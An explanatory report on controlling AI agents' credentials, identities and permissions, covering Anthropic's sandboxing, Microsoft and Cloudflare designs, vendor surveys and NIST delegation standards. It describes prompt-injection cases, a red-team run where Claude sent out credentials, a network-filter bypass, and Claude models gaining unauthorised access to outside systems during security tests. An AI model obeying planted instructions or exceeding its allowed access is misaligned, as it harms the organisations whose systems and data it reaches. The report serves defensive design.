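If a credential never enters the sandbox, neither a confused agent nor an attacker who controls the agent can copy it from there, so this protection doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the attempt.

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running other companies' agents, originally kept the harness (which runs the model's loop), the code Claude wrote and the credentials in one container. An attacker could therefore reach the credentials just by persuading Claude to look around the container. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* described a new design that moves the harness out of the sandbox where tools run code and keeps the session record separate from both.

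Claude calls outside services through an MCP proxy, passing a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the service's credential from a vault, calls the service and returns the result. Neither the sandbox nor the harness receives the credential.

Anthropic considered relying on narrowly scoped tokens instead, but that would have meant assuming that Claude couldn't do much with a limited token. The company expects such assumptions to become less safe as models improve. Narrow scopes are still useful because the vault prevents an agent from copying a credential but not from using it. If a proxy in the invented shop attached the payment key to every request to the payment service, the support agent could still make the payout without seeing the key.

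A proxy can prevent this if it also checks the request. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy handles all communication with GitHub. Before it attaches the real token, it checks the contents of the request, including whether Claude is sending code to the branch the user configured.

Anthropic has extended the design since April. In May, Anthropic announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that customers can now run the sandbox on their own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the model's loop. In June, it added support for command-line tools that read a key from their environment. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, and Anthropic's software substitutes the real key when a request leaves for an approved address.

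The customer still has to choose those addresses. In a June test, the security company Pluto Security found that vault credentials stayed out of the sandbox and that the network controls worked. But the default setting allowed full internet access, so if a customer didn't change it, the credentials would have been safe but the agent could have sent any other data anywhere.

### Failures and what Anthropic learned from them

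Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, Claude Code acted on material from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer. Anthropic advises other developers to treat anything that arrives before the user consents like a request from the internet.

In an internal exercise in February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic's model controls check for actions that the user didn't intend, so they had nothing to detect when the instructions came from the user. Only limits on file and network access would have helped.

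Cowork had a different weakness. Its network filter allowed traffic to one of Anthropic's own addresses, as intended, but an outside researcher showed that files could be sent out through that address. Anthropic concluded that allowing an address also allows the use of every function available there. The filter now checks a request's credential as well as its destination. Anthropic had built the filter itself, while the standard isolation software around it had not failed, so the company now recommends caution with custom security components.

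The most serious failures became public after the May account. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured outside test environment had given them internet access. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A correctly configured boundary would have contained the models despite that willingness.

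### What tight containment costs

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the wider network or the host computer weakens the isolation. This helps explain why so many developers preferred to switch the checks off.

Cowork's first design ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so users couldn't ask Claude what was wrong if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the model's loop outside and left code execution inside, a change it believes weakened security only minimally. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators therefore have to decide which of those servers to trust.

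Isolation can also hinder a company's own security team, because the monitoring software that many companies install on employees' computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Separation can make a product faster. Once Managed Agents stopped creating a container for every session, the median wait for Claude's first output fell by about 60%, because many sessions didn't need one straight away.

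Approvals are easier to set up than a sandbox, but they keep interrupting people. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. Even these enthusiastic customers don't rely on auto mode's classifier for everything. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each call when he works on production infrastructure, and engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block recursive deletes outright. Most companies would probably benefit more from I/O restrictions on the few systems that matter most than from a tight sandbox around everything.

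### Whose permissions an agent should have

In May, Anthropic asked whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions, and suggested that the answer might be a blend of the two. Cowork already partly addresses this by giving its virtual machine a limited token for each session. The token can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

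Inheriting permissions makes the most sense when an agent works for one person. Each connected service already controls what that person may see, so nobody has to design a second set of access rules. In the earlier finance example, Drive withheld the salary file from the analyst because of these existing controls.

A month later, Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argued that this stops working when several people direct the same agent. Claude Tag puts Claude in shared Slack channels, where no single member's permissions would always be right. Agents also keep working after the person who made the request has logged off. Claude therefore has its own accounts, so its actions are easy to distinguish in each service's logs, and an administrator can end its access everywhere by revoking one identity.

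The drawback is that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests limiting Claude's access in a channel to what the least-privileged member may see. That would be safe, but it is hard to reconcile with the same article's observation that the teams who benefit most give Claude broad access from the start.

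As of December 2026, Claude Tag uses both arrangements. Claude has its own accounts in channels and normally uses the individual's account in direct messages. It can also use a person's own connections for a task in a channel if that person agrees. Claude's access in channels isn't always separate from a person's account, however. According to the security company Tenable, Claude Tag reaches some services, including Google Drive, through the login of the administrator who connected them. A channel with this kind of access carries the same risk as the finance manager's shared Drive connection.

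Anthropic plans to add a check that allows an action only if the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions both allow it. This would stop a channel member from using Claude to read a repository they don't have access to. It is less obvious how the check would work for a task that runs overnight, when the requester may have changed jobs since setting it up.

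## Microsoft and Cloudflare: agent identities, inventories and activity records

An organisation can check one agent's settings by hand, but when it has hundreds, people are constantly editing prompts, adding tools and changing jobs, so the records of what each agent can do soon become outdated. To address this, Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that every agent have its own lasting identity and a named person responsible for it. In August, Cloudflare, which runs a global network and sells security services on it, published Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*. The paper proposes issuing a new credential for every task.

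Both companies sell the kind of controls they recommend. Microsoft makes agent identities available to every customer of Entra, its IAM system, but customers need further licences to block risky agents or use Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Silverlock writes that a programmable network and computing platform, which is what Cloudflare sells, can put all the necessary controls in an agent's path. Neither publication reports a test of whether its design prevents incidents.

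### From a registered agent to its tools

Suppose a purchasing team wants an agent to draft replies to suppliers who ask about unpaid invoices. Under Microsoft's July guidance and its product documentation, the team would set the agent up like this:

1. The team registers the agent and records what it may do and why. It names an owner, who manages the agent technically, and a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides when to retire it. Microsoft requires at least one sponsor.
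2. Entra gives the agent its own identity, based on a blueprint, which is a template that several agents can share.
3. An administrator assigns a role that fits one small task and limits it by resource, type of data and operation. Reading and writing get separate roles. If a job occasionally needs more power, the agent gets it for that job only.
4. A developer lists the agent's MCP servers in a file called the tool manifest, and an administrator grants the permission each server needs.
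5. Every service the agent calls checks its role and scope again, even if other software has already done so.

The fourth step prevents a developer from extending the agent's access just by editing its tool list. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage tools*, adding a server to the manifest changes only the file. The agent can't use that server in production until a Global Administrator, who has the highest level of access, approves the permission.

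The permission may still be much broader than the task, even when it matches the manifest. In Microsoft's sample manifest, the mail server has the scope McpServers.Mail.All, which Microsoft's software copies from a catalogue. According to Microsoft (2025), the mail server can create, update, delete and reply to messages. If the purchasing agent uses this server, it gets permission to delete suppliers' emails, although it only needs to draft answers.

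Blueprints can also widen access, because agents inherit permissions from them. For a given application, an administrator chooses whether agents inherit a fixed list of permissions or what Microsoft calls "all allowed scopes". With the second option, any scope later added to the blueprint for that application passes automatically to the blueprint's agents. If somebody adds calendar access for another team's agent that shares the blueprint, the purchasing agent could get it as well. Microsoft recommends starting with a fixed list of essential permissions.

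Reviewers who check each permission separately can also miss a dangerous combination. An agent that can read contracts and send email can send contracts to outsiders, even if each permission looked reasonable to the person who approved it. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to analyse an agent's permissions together.

### When the agent or its owner changes

Microsoft describes a common way for an agent's permissions to grow. A team gives the agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants broader access than the agent needs instead of designing a new role, and never revisits the decision.

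As a remedy, Microsoft proposes mandatory re-approval whenever a workflow changes materially, along with regular reviews, but it doesn't define a material change. Adding a server forces an administrator to act, but a developer who rewrites the prompt may not think of it as a change to permissions.

Entra can grant an agent access through packages that expire. The sponsor gets a notice beforehand and can either request an extension, which needs fresh approval, or let the access lapse. This seems more dependable than a quarterly review, because access ends even if nobody notices a change or remembers the agent.

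When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers responsibility for the agent to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft calls this transfer automatic in one guide but elsewhere lists it as a workflow task to configure. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows the transfer happens without notification. The inventory would then show a valid sponsor who may not know the agent exists. Administrators can set up emails to notify the manager and any co-sponsors.

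An administrator can retire or stop an agent by disabling its identity, which blocks its access and prevents it from getting new tokens. Disabling the blueprint stops every agent based on it. An administrator can also block all agents in the organisation, but Microsoft warns that this can break existing services and lead teams to use ordinary application identities, which are harder to recognise as agents.

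Sponsors can disable an agent too, without an administrator's role. They can't turn it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This restriction is sensible because stopping a misbehaving agent may interrupt some work, but restarting it might restore access that an investigator had deliberately removed.

Disabling an Entra identity doesn't cancel credentials that other companies issued. If the PocketOS agent had used an Entra identity, disabling that identity would have left the Railway token working. Microsoft recommends rehearsing the whole shutdown, including replacing credentials and reversing the agent's changes, the way teams test other features.

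### Cloudflare's credential for one task

Silverlock treats each run of an agent on one task as something to authorise afresh. The Agent Access Model has five principles:

1. A credential lasts no longer than its task. It works only with a key held by the harness, so somebody who steals the token alone can't use it.
2. The harness and the network enforce the limits. The prompt expresses what the organisation wants.
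3. People approve only decisions that deserve their attention, such as a new type of task or an especially risky action.
4. Policy owners revise permissions using records of what agents did, and the changes apply only to future tasks.
5. An agent's permissions can shrink during a task but never grow.

An organisation writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, Cloudflare's proposed access engine works out the most the agent may do:

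task's permissions = template ∩ starter's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ resource owner's and organisation's policies

As with AWS policies, an action is allowed only if it appears in every set. A person who can't read the payroll can't start a task that reads it, even if the template allows that action.

Silverlock explains the fifth principle with a hypothetical agent that checks a finance team's accounts every night. The agent gets ten minutes to fetch a report from a payment processor, compare it with two ledgers and post a summary to a finance channel. It can also open a support case with the processor.

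The report is confidential, so the harness holds it back while a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. The agent receives the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the agent if it tries to follow the instruction, and the network blocks it if it tries to connect directly instead.

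The agent could still leak data through a free-text summary, so Silverlock's example limits the summary to a status and numerical totals.

Protection of this kind can also block useful actions, as the example shows. The support desk handles exceptions, but the agent will presumably find most of them by comparing the ledgers, after which it can no longer contact the desk. Reporting an exception would require a separately authorised task. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet policy will block harmless actions, and suggests using those refusals to refine the next template.

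Microsoft's agents, by contrast, keep a minimal role and gain extra permissions temporarily when a workflow needs them. This fits more easily into systems that companies already run, but an agent that has read a malicious email could request more permissions mid-task. Under Cloudflare's model, a person can approve a risky action only if the task's current limits include it. Any action outside those limits needs a new task, even if the original task allowed it before the Trust Ratchet removed it.

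The fourth principle covers how to work out what "least" privilege means for a given task. The system proposes removing a permission that many successful runs never use, and it may propose adding one when a refusal keeps coinciding with failed work. A policy owner decides in both cases, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine.

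Silverlock acknowledges that the model doesn't cover agents shared by people with different permissions, the problem Anthropic met with Claude Tag. If an agent summarises figures that only Alice may see and then answers Bob in the same conversation, it can reveal the figures to him. One possible solution is to label each piece of information with the authority under which the agent obtained it and check those labels before each answer. Silverlock doesn't know of any widely used system that does this end to end.

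### How an inventory goes out of date

An inventory can go out of date after somebody checks it, because the prompt, tools, permissions and people involved can each change separately. Detecting each kind of change requires a different comparison.

| What happened | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| A tool gained a function | Current tool list against the approved list, then against the prompt |
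| Somebody edited the prompt | Prompt against tool list |
| A developer removed a tool but its permission remained | Tool list against token scopes |
| The agent stopped needing a permission | Token scopes against actual use |
| An owner or sponsor left | Names in the inventory against the staff directory |
| Nobody registered the agent | Inventory against devices, sign-ins and network traffic |

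A new function is easy to miss because the tool's name stays the same. If a mail server that could only search gains the ability to send, an agent whose existing scope covers the whole server can send mail without new approval. Microsoft advises organisations to reassess approved servers when it updates its catalogue or when developers modify their own servers, but someone still has to notice the update. Filtering tools by attribute, as Uppala's proxy does, won't catch the new function if the tool keeps its old tag.

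Comparing the prompt with the tool list is the hardest of these checks to automate. A program can compare two lists of functions, but a person or another model has to decide whether "help suppliers with their invoices" includes sending a payment date. The written purpose called for in the July guidance makes this easier, though it can also go out of date.

Microsoft's security product, Defender, includes an inventory that stores repeated snapshots of each agent's configuration. An administrator can compare the latest snapshot with an earlier one to find a changed tool. Microsoft says the inventory also covers agents on some other companies' platforms and those found on employees' computers, but parts of it are still in preview.

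Comparisons that start from the inventory miss unregistered agents, so the search for them has to start from activity. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers in an early-access programme could search Windows devices for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own machine, and block the common ways of running it. It planned to cover Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent too. This method finds only agents that the software recognises.

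An agent is harder to find when it uses an employee's own login, as Kiro did at Amazon if the employees' version of events is right. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations surveyed said they couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, which is another reason to give agents their own identities.

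### What a log entry needs

A log must record enough to link each action to the permission that allowed it. Microsoft lists the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time, any user it was acting for, and an identifier that links records across systems. Silverlock adds the task template, the component that made the decision, the decision itself and the outcome. Each entry should also show whether the agent read, created, updated or deleted data, since reading ten thousand records poses a very different risk from changing them.

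To check for drift, reviewers also need each entry to record the versions of the prompt and tool list in force at the time. Neither company lists both, although a task template could identify them. Without these versions, an investigator in June can't easily tell whether an action in April broke the rules that applied then.

Suppose the purchasing team reviews its agent at the end of June. In March it had changed the prompt so that the agent only drafts replies and a person sends them. It had also removed a calendar tool. The team compares its records for the past 90 days:

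| Function | Prompt | Tool list | Permission | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search messages | Allows | Listed | Granted | 2,140 |
| Draft a reply | Allows | Listed | Granted | 615 |
| Send a reply | Forbids | Listed | Granted | 0 |
| Delete a message | Doesn't mention | Listed | Granted | 2 |
| Read the calendar | Doesn't mention | Removed | Granted | 0 |

Comparing the prompt with the tool list shows that the agent doesn't need two of its functions, sending and deleting. Comparing the tool list with the permissions shows that nobody revoked its calendar access. Comparing the permissions with actual use confirms that the agent no longer sends mail or reads the calendar.

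The two deletions are the interesting part. A review based only on use would keep the permission to delete, because the agent has used it. The prompt doesn't mention deletion and the job doesn't require it, so the team opens the log entry for the first one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and run | 14 May, 09:12; run 8841 |
| Agent | Supplier-mail agent, own identity |
| Started by | A purchasing clerk |
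| Versions | Prompt 7, tool list 3 |
| Role and scope | Mail assistant; McpServers.Mail.All |
| Action and resource | Delete; one message in the invoices mailbox |
| Decision | Mail server allowed the request |
| Outcome | Message deleted |
| Linking identifier | Connects the model's request, the harness's call and the mail server's record |

The entry shows that the agent deleted the message under the current prompt and that the mail server allowed it because the scope was broad. It doesn't show why the agent tried to delete the message. To investigate, the team can use the run number to find the emails the agent had just read, one of which might contain a planted instruction. Alternatively, the clerk may have asked the agent to tidy up.

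An administrator can revoke the calendar permission immediately. It is harder to stop the agent deleting and sending mail if the only available mail permission covers the whole server. The company could build its own MCP server that can only search mail and write drafts, submit it for approval and then revoke the broader permission. Changing the prompt to forbid deletion would be quicker, but the agent would still have permission to delete mail.

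Even a careful log has gaps. The harness can record the tool calls it handles, and the network can record connections but often not their contents. The PocketOS agent may have sent its own encrypted web request from a command line, in which case the network log might show only that it contacted Railway. Silverlock wants organisations to state such gaps openly and to use logs produced by software outside the model. An agent's own account, such as the "confession" at PocketOS, would not qualify, because whatever misleads an agent can also distort its description of what it did.

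Logs are risky to keep because they can contain information about customers and employees. Silverlock argues that records can be useful without including every prompt and response in full. That is right for routine checks, but the purchasing team would need the text of the emails to investigate the deletion, so it has to decide how long to keep the emails.

### What the surveys measure

Most figures on how well organisations control their agents come from surveys, and security vendors paid for the two most relevant. Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Help Net Security summarised it as showing that 70% of organisations "let agents act without human sign-off". The article itself, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), gives the narrower finding that 70%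 now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. A company that dropped one minor approval could answer yes while still reviewing everything important.

The 49% figure also includes only respondents who said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so a company that records nearly all actions should answer no. When the same people were asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, 84% said yes. The gap between the two answers is probably more informative than either number.

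*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 76% of the organisations surveyed had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. These included AI recommendations that would have created a risk if followed (35%), connections made without security approval (26%) and unauthorised actions (24%). Only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, but the other 75% may also have such limits, because each respondent could choose only two controls.

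The second survey is *Agents Without Guardrails*, an August 2026 report by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). EMA prepared it for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, the survey covered 202 IT and security leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

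EMA found that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or, in TechInformed's fuller wording, its "authorized access". These are different problems, because an agent can go beyond its purpose while using access that somebody deliberately granted, as the purchasing agent did when it deleted emails. The 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact with 36% who reported a near miss. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that the impact included data exposure, disruption, financial consequences and damage to reputation. Some of the near misses may be cases where a control worked.

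If the 202 respondents were a random sample, the 65% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A larger problem is that the figure counts organisations rather than agents or actions, so a company with one incident among a thousand agents counts the same as a company with daily incidents from a single agent. Companies with good monitoring may also report more incidents because they notice more, so a high figure can partly reflect better controls.

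The surveys are more useful for what organisations admit they lack. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that just over 46% of EMA's respondents said they couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, and 47% said they had no reliable inventory of agents. Illumio's respondents reported similar gaps in auditing, though they were asked a different question. People have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own controls, so these answers are probably more credible than the claim by 94% of EMA's respondents that they were at least somewhat confident their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access.

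EMA also found that organisations had ended or indefinitely paused about 30% of their pilot projects, and that many of those pilots left working credentials behind. Without buying anything new, a company can look for these credentials by comparing its list of live credentials with its list of current projects.

Neither set of published results compares incident rates between organisations that use identities, inventories or task credentials and those that don't. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because organisations with more agents have more reason to buy the controls, and better logs reveal more incidents. A company could get better evidence by giving task credentials to a random half of a group of similar agents and logging every out-of-scope attempt in both halves the same way.

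## NIST's agent identity project: passing a person's authority to an agent

Microsoft and Cloudflare describe how to identify and limit agents with their own products. But an agent often calls services from several companies, and each service needs a credential that shows who sent the request and on whose behalf. This requires shared standards, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is studying which existing identity standards could work for agents.

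NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, runs the project. It published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April.

### What NIST asked, and where the project stands

The concept paper covers agents that an organisation runs itself, for office work, security or software development. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a stranger's shopping agent, though NIST may add them later.

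Several of its questions on authorisation concern delegation, in which a person or agent passes some authority to another agent. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, convey what it intends to do, and link its identity to that of a person who approves its actions. They also ask whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools or data. An agent that combines several sources may produce something more sensitive than any one of them. A clerk allowed to look up individual orders, for instance, might not be entitled to a table of the whole quarter's sales.

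The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, proposed giving an identity to the environment an agent runs in, together with the specific capabilities the agent needs. It argued that this would provide a place to review the agent's actions without asking the user to consent to each one.

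The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

NIST intends the project to end in a practice guide that describes an example system built in the NCCoE's laboratories and the lessons learned from building it. The guide will be voluntary to follow. It had not been published by mid-November, and the summary of Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as "planned". For now, organisations have the concept paper and some blog posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), from October.

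### Five practices that NIST criticises

Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the concept paper, drew on the comments for *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post. They criticise five ways people give agents access, most of which security teams were already trying to eliminate before agents existed.

#### Shared credentials

People often give an agent their own login, so the services it uses can't tell the agent from the person. This matters most in finance and health care, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

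This is easier inside a company than for consumers, because a shop has no control over how its customers identify their agents. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage. In comments to NIST published by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, industry coalitions similarly asked for a way for people to authorise an agent for a specific task without exposing their main credentials.

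#### Long-lived keys

A fixed API key quickly connects an agent to a service, but it doesn't prove who is using it. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, often for everything the service offers. A long-lived token may have a narrower scope, but a thief can usually use it just as easily. People also leave keys and tokens in configuration files and logs, as PocketOS did.

Fisher and Galluzzo point out that many agents run only briefly, but their credentials last much longer. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

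#### Broad access

An administrator can attach an overly broad role to either an old key or a modern token, so replacing keys with tokens doesn't by itself make access narrow. Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to make this problem worse, since an agent may quickly try many routes to a goal. Even an agent with tight limits may find and use a forgotten credential, so the organisation also has to clean up credentials elsewhere.

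#### Agents run under local user accounts

An agent on an employee's computer commonly runs under that employee's account and inherits its access, as employees described at Amazon. The agent can then be mistaken for the employee, and it becomes harder to keep a central inventory of agents.

Fisher and Galluzzo accept that people will keep running agents locally. They recommend a secured harness that limits the agent from the start, or a sandbox like the one Anthropic offers for Claude Code.

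#### Over-reliance on human approval

NIST compares approval fatigue, which Anthropic noticed among Claude Code's users, to an attack on login systems. In that attack, a thief who has the victim's password sends repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one.

An MCP server poses a different risk when it requests user input, because it could ask for a password. The protocol includes a warning against using such requests for sensitive information. Fisher and Galluzzo point to "flight plans", in which a person approves the agent's planned actions in advance, as a way to reduce the number of requests.

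### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks a purchasing agent to check whether the company has paid invoice 4471 and draft a reply to the supplier. The purchasing agent hands the lookup to a second agent, the lookup agent, which specialises in accounts. The lookup agent calls an MCP server connected to the invoice system.

The clerk can read, edit and approve invoices from every supplier, but this job requires reading only one. If both agents used the clerk's token, the invoice server would receive a request that looked like the clerk's own and carried authority to approve payments. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes how an investigator checking the log would then see a legitimate employee working at 2 a.m., with no indication that a machine had acted alone.

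Before the task starts, the company needs to have set up SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). SPIFFE gives each agent a cryptographic identity it can use to prove which program it is. SCIM creates and updates each agent's accounts across the company's systems, and removes them when the company retires the agent. SCIM doesn't authenticate agents or authorise their requests.

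The task then goes like this:

1. **The clerk starts the task.** The clerk signs in to a chat application, which gets a token from the company's authorization server. The application uses OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a program act for people without having their passwords. It sends the token to the purchasing agent with the clerk's request.
2. **The purchasing agent delegates the lookup.** It presents the clerk's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a new token to send to the lookup agent. This is token exchange, an extension of OAuth. The new token names both the clerk and the purchasing agent, and leaves out the permission to draft emails.
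3. **The lookup agent narrows the request.** It makes its own exchange and asks to read invoice 4471 alone. An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "invoices.read", which isn't well suited to naming a single invoice. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let the agent send a structured description instead, with the action and the invoice number in separate fields.
4. **The lookup agent calls the invoice server.** It signs a small proof with a private key that never leaves it. The authorization server has already tied the token to that key, using a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Somebody who copied the token from a log could not use it without the key.
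5. **The invoice server decides.** It checks the token and the proof, then asks the company's policy service whether the clerk may read this invoice. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, sets a common format for the question and the answer, so the company can change its policy service without rewriting the invoice server.

The tokens, much simplified, look like this:

| Field | Clerk to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to lookup agent | Lookup agent to invoice server |
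|---|---|---|---|
| User | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Acting agent | None yet | Purchasing agent | Lookup agent, with the purchasing agent listed behind it |
| Audience | Purchasing agent | Lookup agent | Invoice server |
| Scope | Read this supplier's invoices; draft emails | Read this supplier's invoices | Read invoice 4471 |
| Expires | 10:30 | 10:10 | 10:03 |

The user stays the same throughout, while the audience changes at every hop because each token is meant for one recipient. The scope should only ever shrink:

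invoice server's token ⊆ lookup agent's token ⊆ purchasing agent's token ⊆ clerk's own permissions

where ⊆ means that every action in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

#### What the narrowing prevents

If the notes on invoice 4471 contain a planted instruction to approve the payment, the lookup agent may try to follow it. The invoice server would accept an approval request from the clerk, but it rejects the agent's because none of the tokens in the chain permits approvals.

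The narrowing does less to stop the lookup agent from reading other invoices. Its token for the invoice server covers only invoice 4471, but it got that token by using a broader one that covers all of the supplier's invoices. Until the broader token expires at 10:10, the lookup agent can use it to request a token for invoice 4472. The narrower token mainly limits what the invoice server, or anyone who stole the token, could do with it. To restrict the lookup agent itself, the purchasing agent would have to name the invoice when it delegates the job, so it would need to know the number already.

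Token exchange doesn't guarantee a smaller scope, either. An agent can request one, but the authorization server's policy determines what the agent gets. A badly configured server could return a token with more authority than the one it received.

#### What MCP requires

MCP's optional authorisation rules, which build on OAuth, apply to the lookup agent's call to the invoice server. Booth and colleagues report that, as of February, these rules followed the draft of OAuth 2.1, which tidies up the earlier version.

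When the lookup agent's software requests a token, it must specify which server the token is for. An MCP server is allowed to accept only tokens issued for it, so the invoice server would reject the token that the purchasing agent sent to the lookup agent, even though that token grants permission to read the same invoice.

Since its June 2025 version, MCP has also barred servers from forwarding a client's token to another service. If the invoice server needs to query a separate payments database, it has to get its own token. Without this rule, the database might accept a token issued for the invoice server, and its logs could attribute the query to the wrong program.

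These rules don't cover how the purchasing agent passed the job to the lookup agent. A company could follow all of them and still let both agents share a token that carries the clerk's full authority, as long as the token was issued for the invoice server.

#### Which standards are finished

| Standard | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Finished in 2012; version 2.1 was a draft in February 2026 |
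| SCIM 2.0 | Finished in 2015 |
| OAuth token exchange | Finished in 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Finished in 2023 |
| DPoP | Finished in 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Published by an open-source project and in use |
| AuthZEN Authorization API | Version 1.0 finished in 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Draft |

Transaction Tokens are meant for the services behind the invoice server. A request may pass through several internal services, and each may receive only the identity of the service that called it. A Transaction Token would carry signed details of the original request to all of them, so an archive could check that it was still handling the clerk's question about invoice 4471. NIST also mentions WIMSE, a related effort to identify programs that work across several systems, as an emerging standard.

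A company could therefore build most of the invoice example now, but few seem to have done so. Darinor writes that most developers' agent software still impersonates its users, without giving figures. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in response to a separate request that the infrastructure for detailed access control "is still maturing in its use and deployment".

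### Where delegation still has gaps

The invoice example is easy because it involves two agents, one company and one user, and takes a few minutes. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025, describes harder cases, including agents that delegate repeatedly, work after the user has left, or cross from one organisation to another.

The lookup agent might pass part of its work to a third agent, which might create a fourth. Token exchange can record the whole chain, but under the standard, the receiving service bases its decision only on the user and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed just for information. If the company distrusts the purchasing agent, the invoice server can't rely on the standard check to reject work that came through that agent. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange earlier in the chain.

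An agent's work may outlast the user's session. If the clerk wants the agent to check for payment every night for a month, a token that expires at 10:30 won't work, and a month-long token would bring back the problem of long-lived keys. The company could instead record the clerk's standing permission and issue a short-lived token each night, after checking that the clerk still works in purchasing. It would also have to decide what should happen if the clerk changes jobs during the month.

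**Cancellation.** The clerk may notice a mistake at 10:01 and cancel the task. A service that checks tokens by their signatures, without contacting the authorization server, will keep accepting the lookup agent's token until it expires at 10:03. A two-minute delay is tolerable for reading an invoice but could be far too long for making payments. Checking with the authorization server at every call would remove the delay, but calls would be slower and the service would stop working whenever the authorization server did.

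If the lookup agent belongs to an outside accounting firm, that firm's systems have to recognise the purchasing company's users and agents, and the two companies have to agree on what each permission means. "Read invoices" might include bank details at one company but not at the other. The concept paper focuses on an organisation's own agents, which avoids part of this problem, but companies that buy agents from suppliers will still face it.

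South's paper also covers agents that act for more than one person. Anthropic and Cloudflare have not yet fully solved this problem for shared conversations. Each invoice token has one user, so it is unclear how the tokens would work when the clerk and a colleague direct the same agent.

### Whether a valid permission still serves the task

A commenter on NIST's post raised a more basic objection. An agent may receive authority at the start and then switch tools, delegate or find another data source. Every identity and permission can be valid without anyone knowing whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. The commenter thought most of the remaining work lay between "authorized at the start" and "still authorized as execution changes".

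In the invoice example, suppose invoice 4471 has an internal note saying that the company would accept a 10% price rise. The lookup agent returns the whole invoice, and the purchasing agent mentions the note in its draft to the supplier. Both agents have stayed within their scopes and used valid tokens. The supplier will learn about the note unless the clerk catches it when reviewing the draft.

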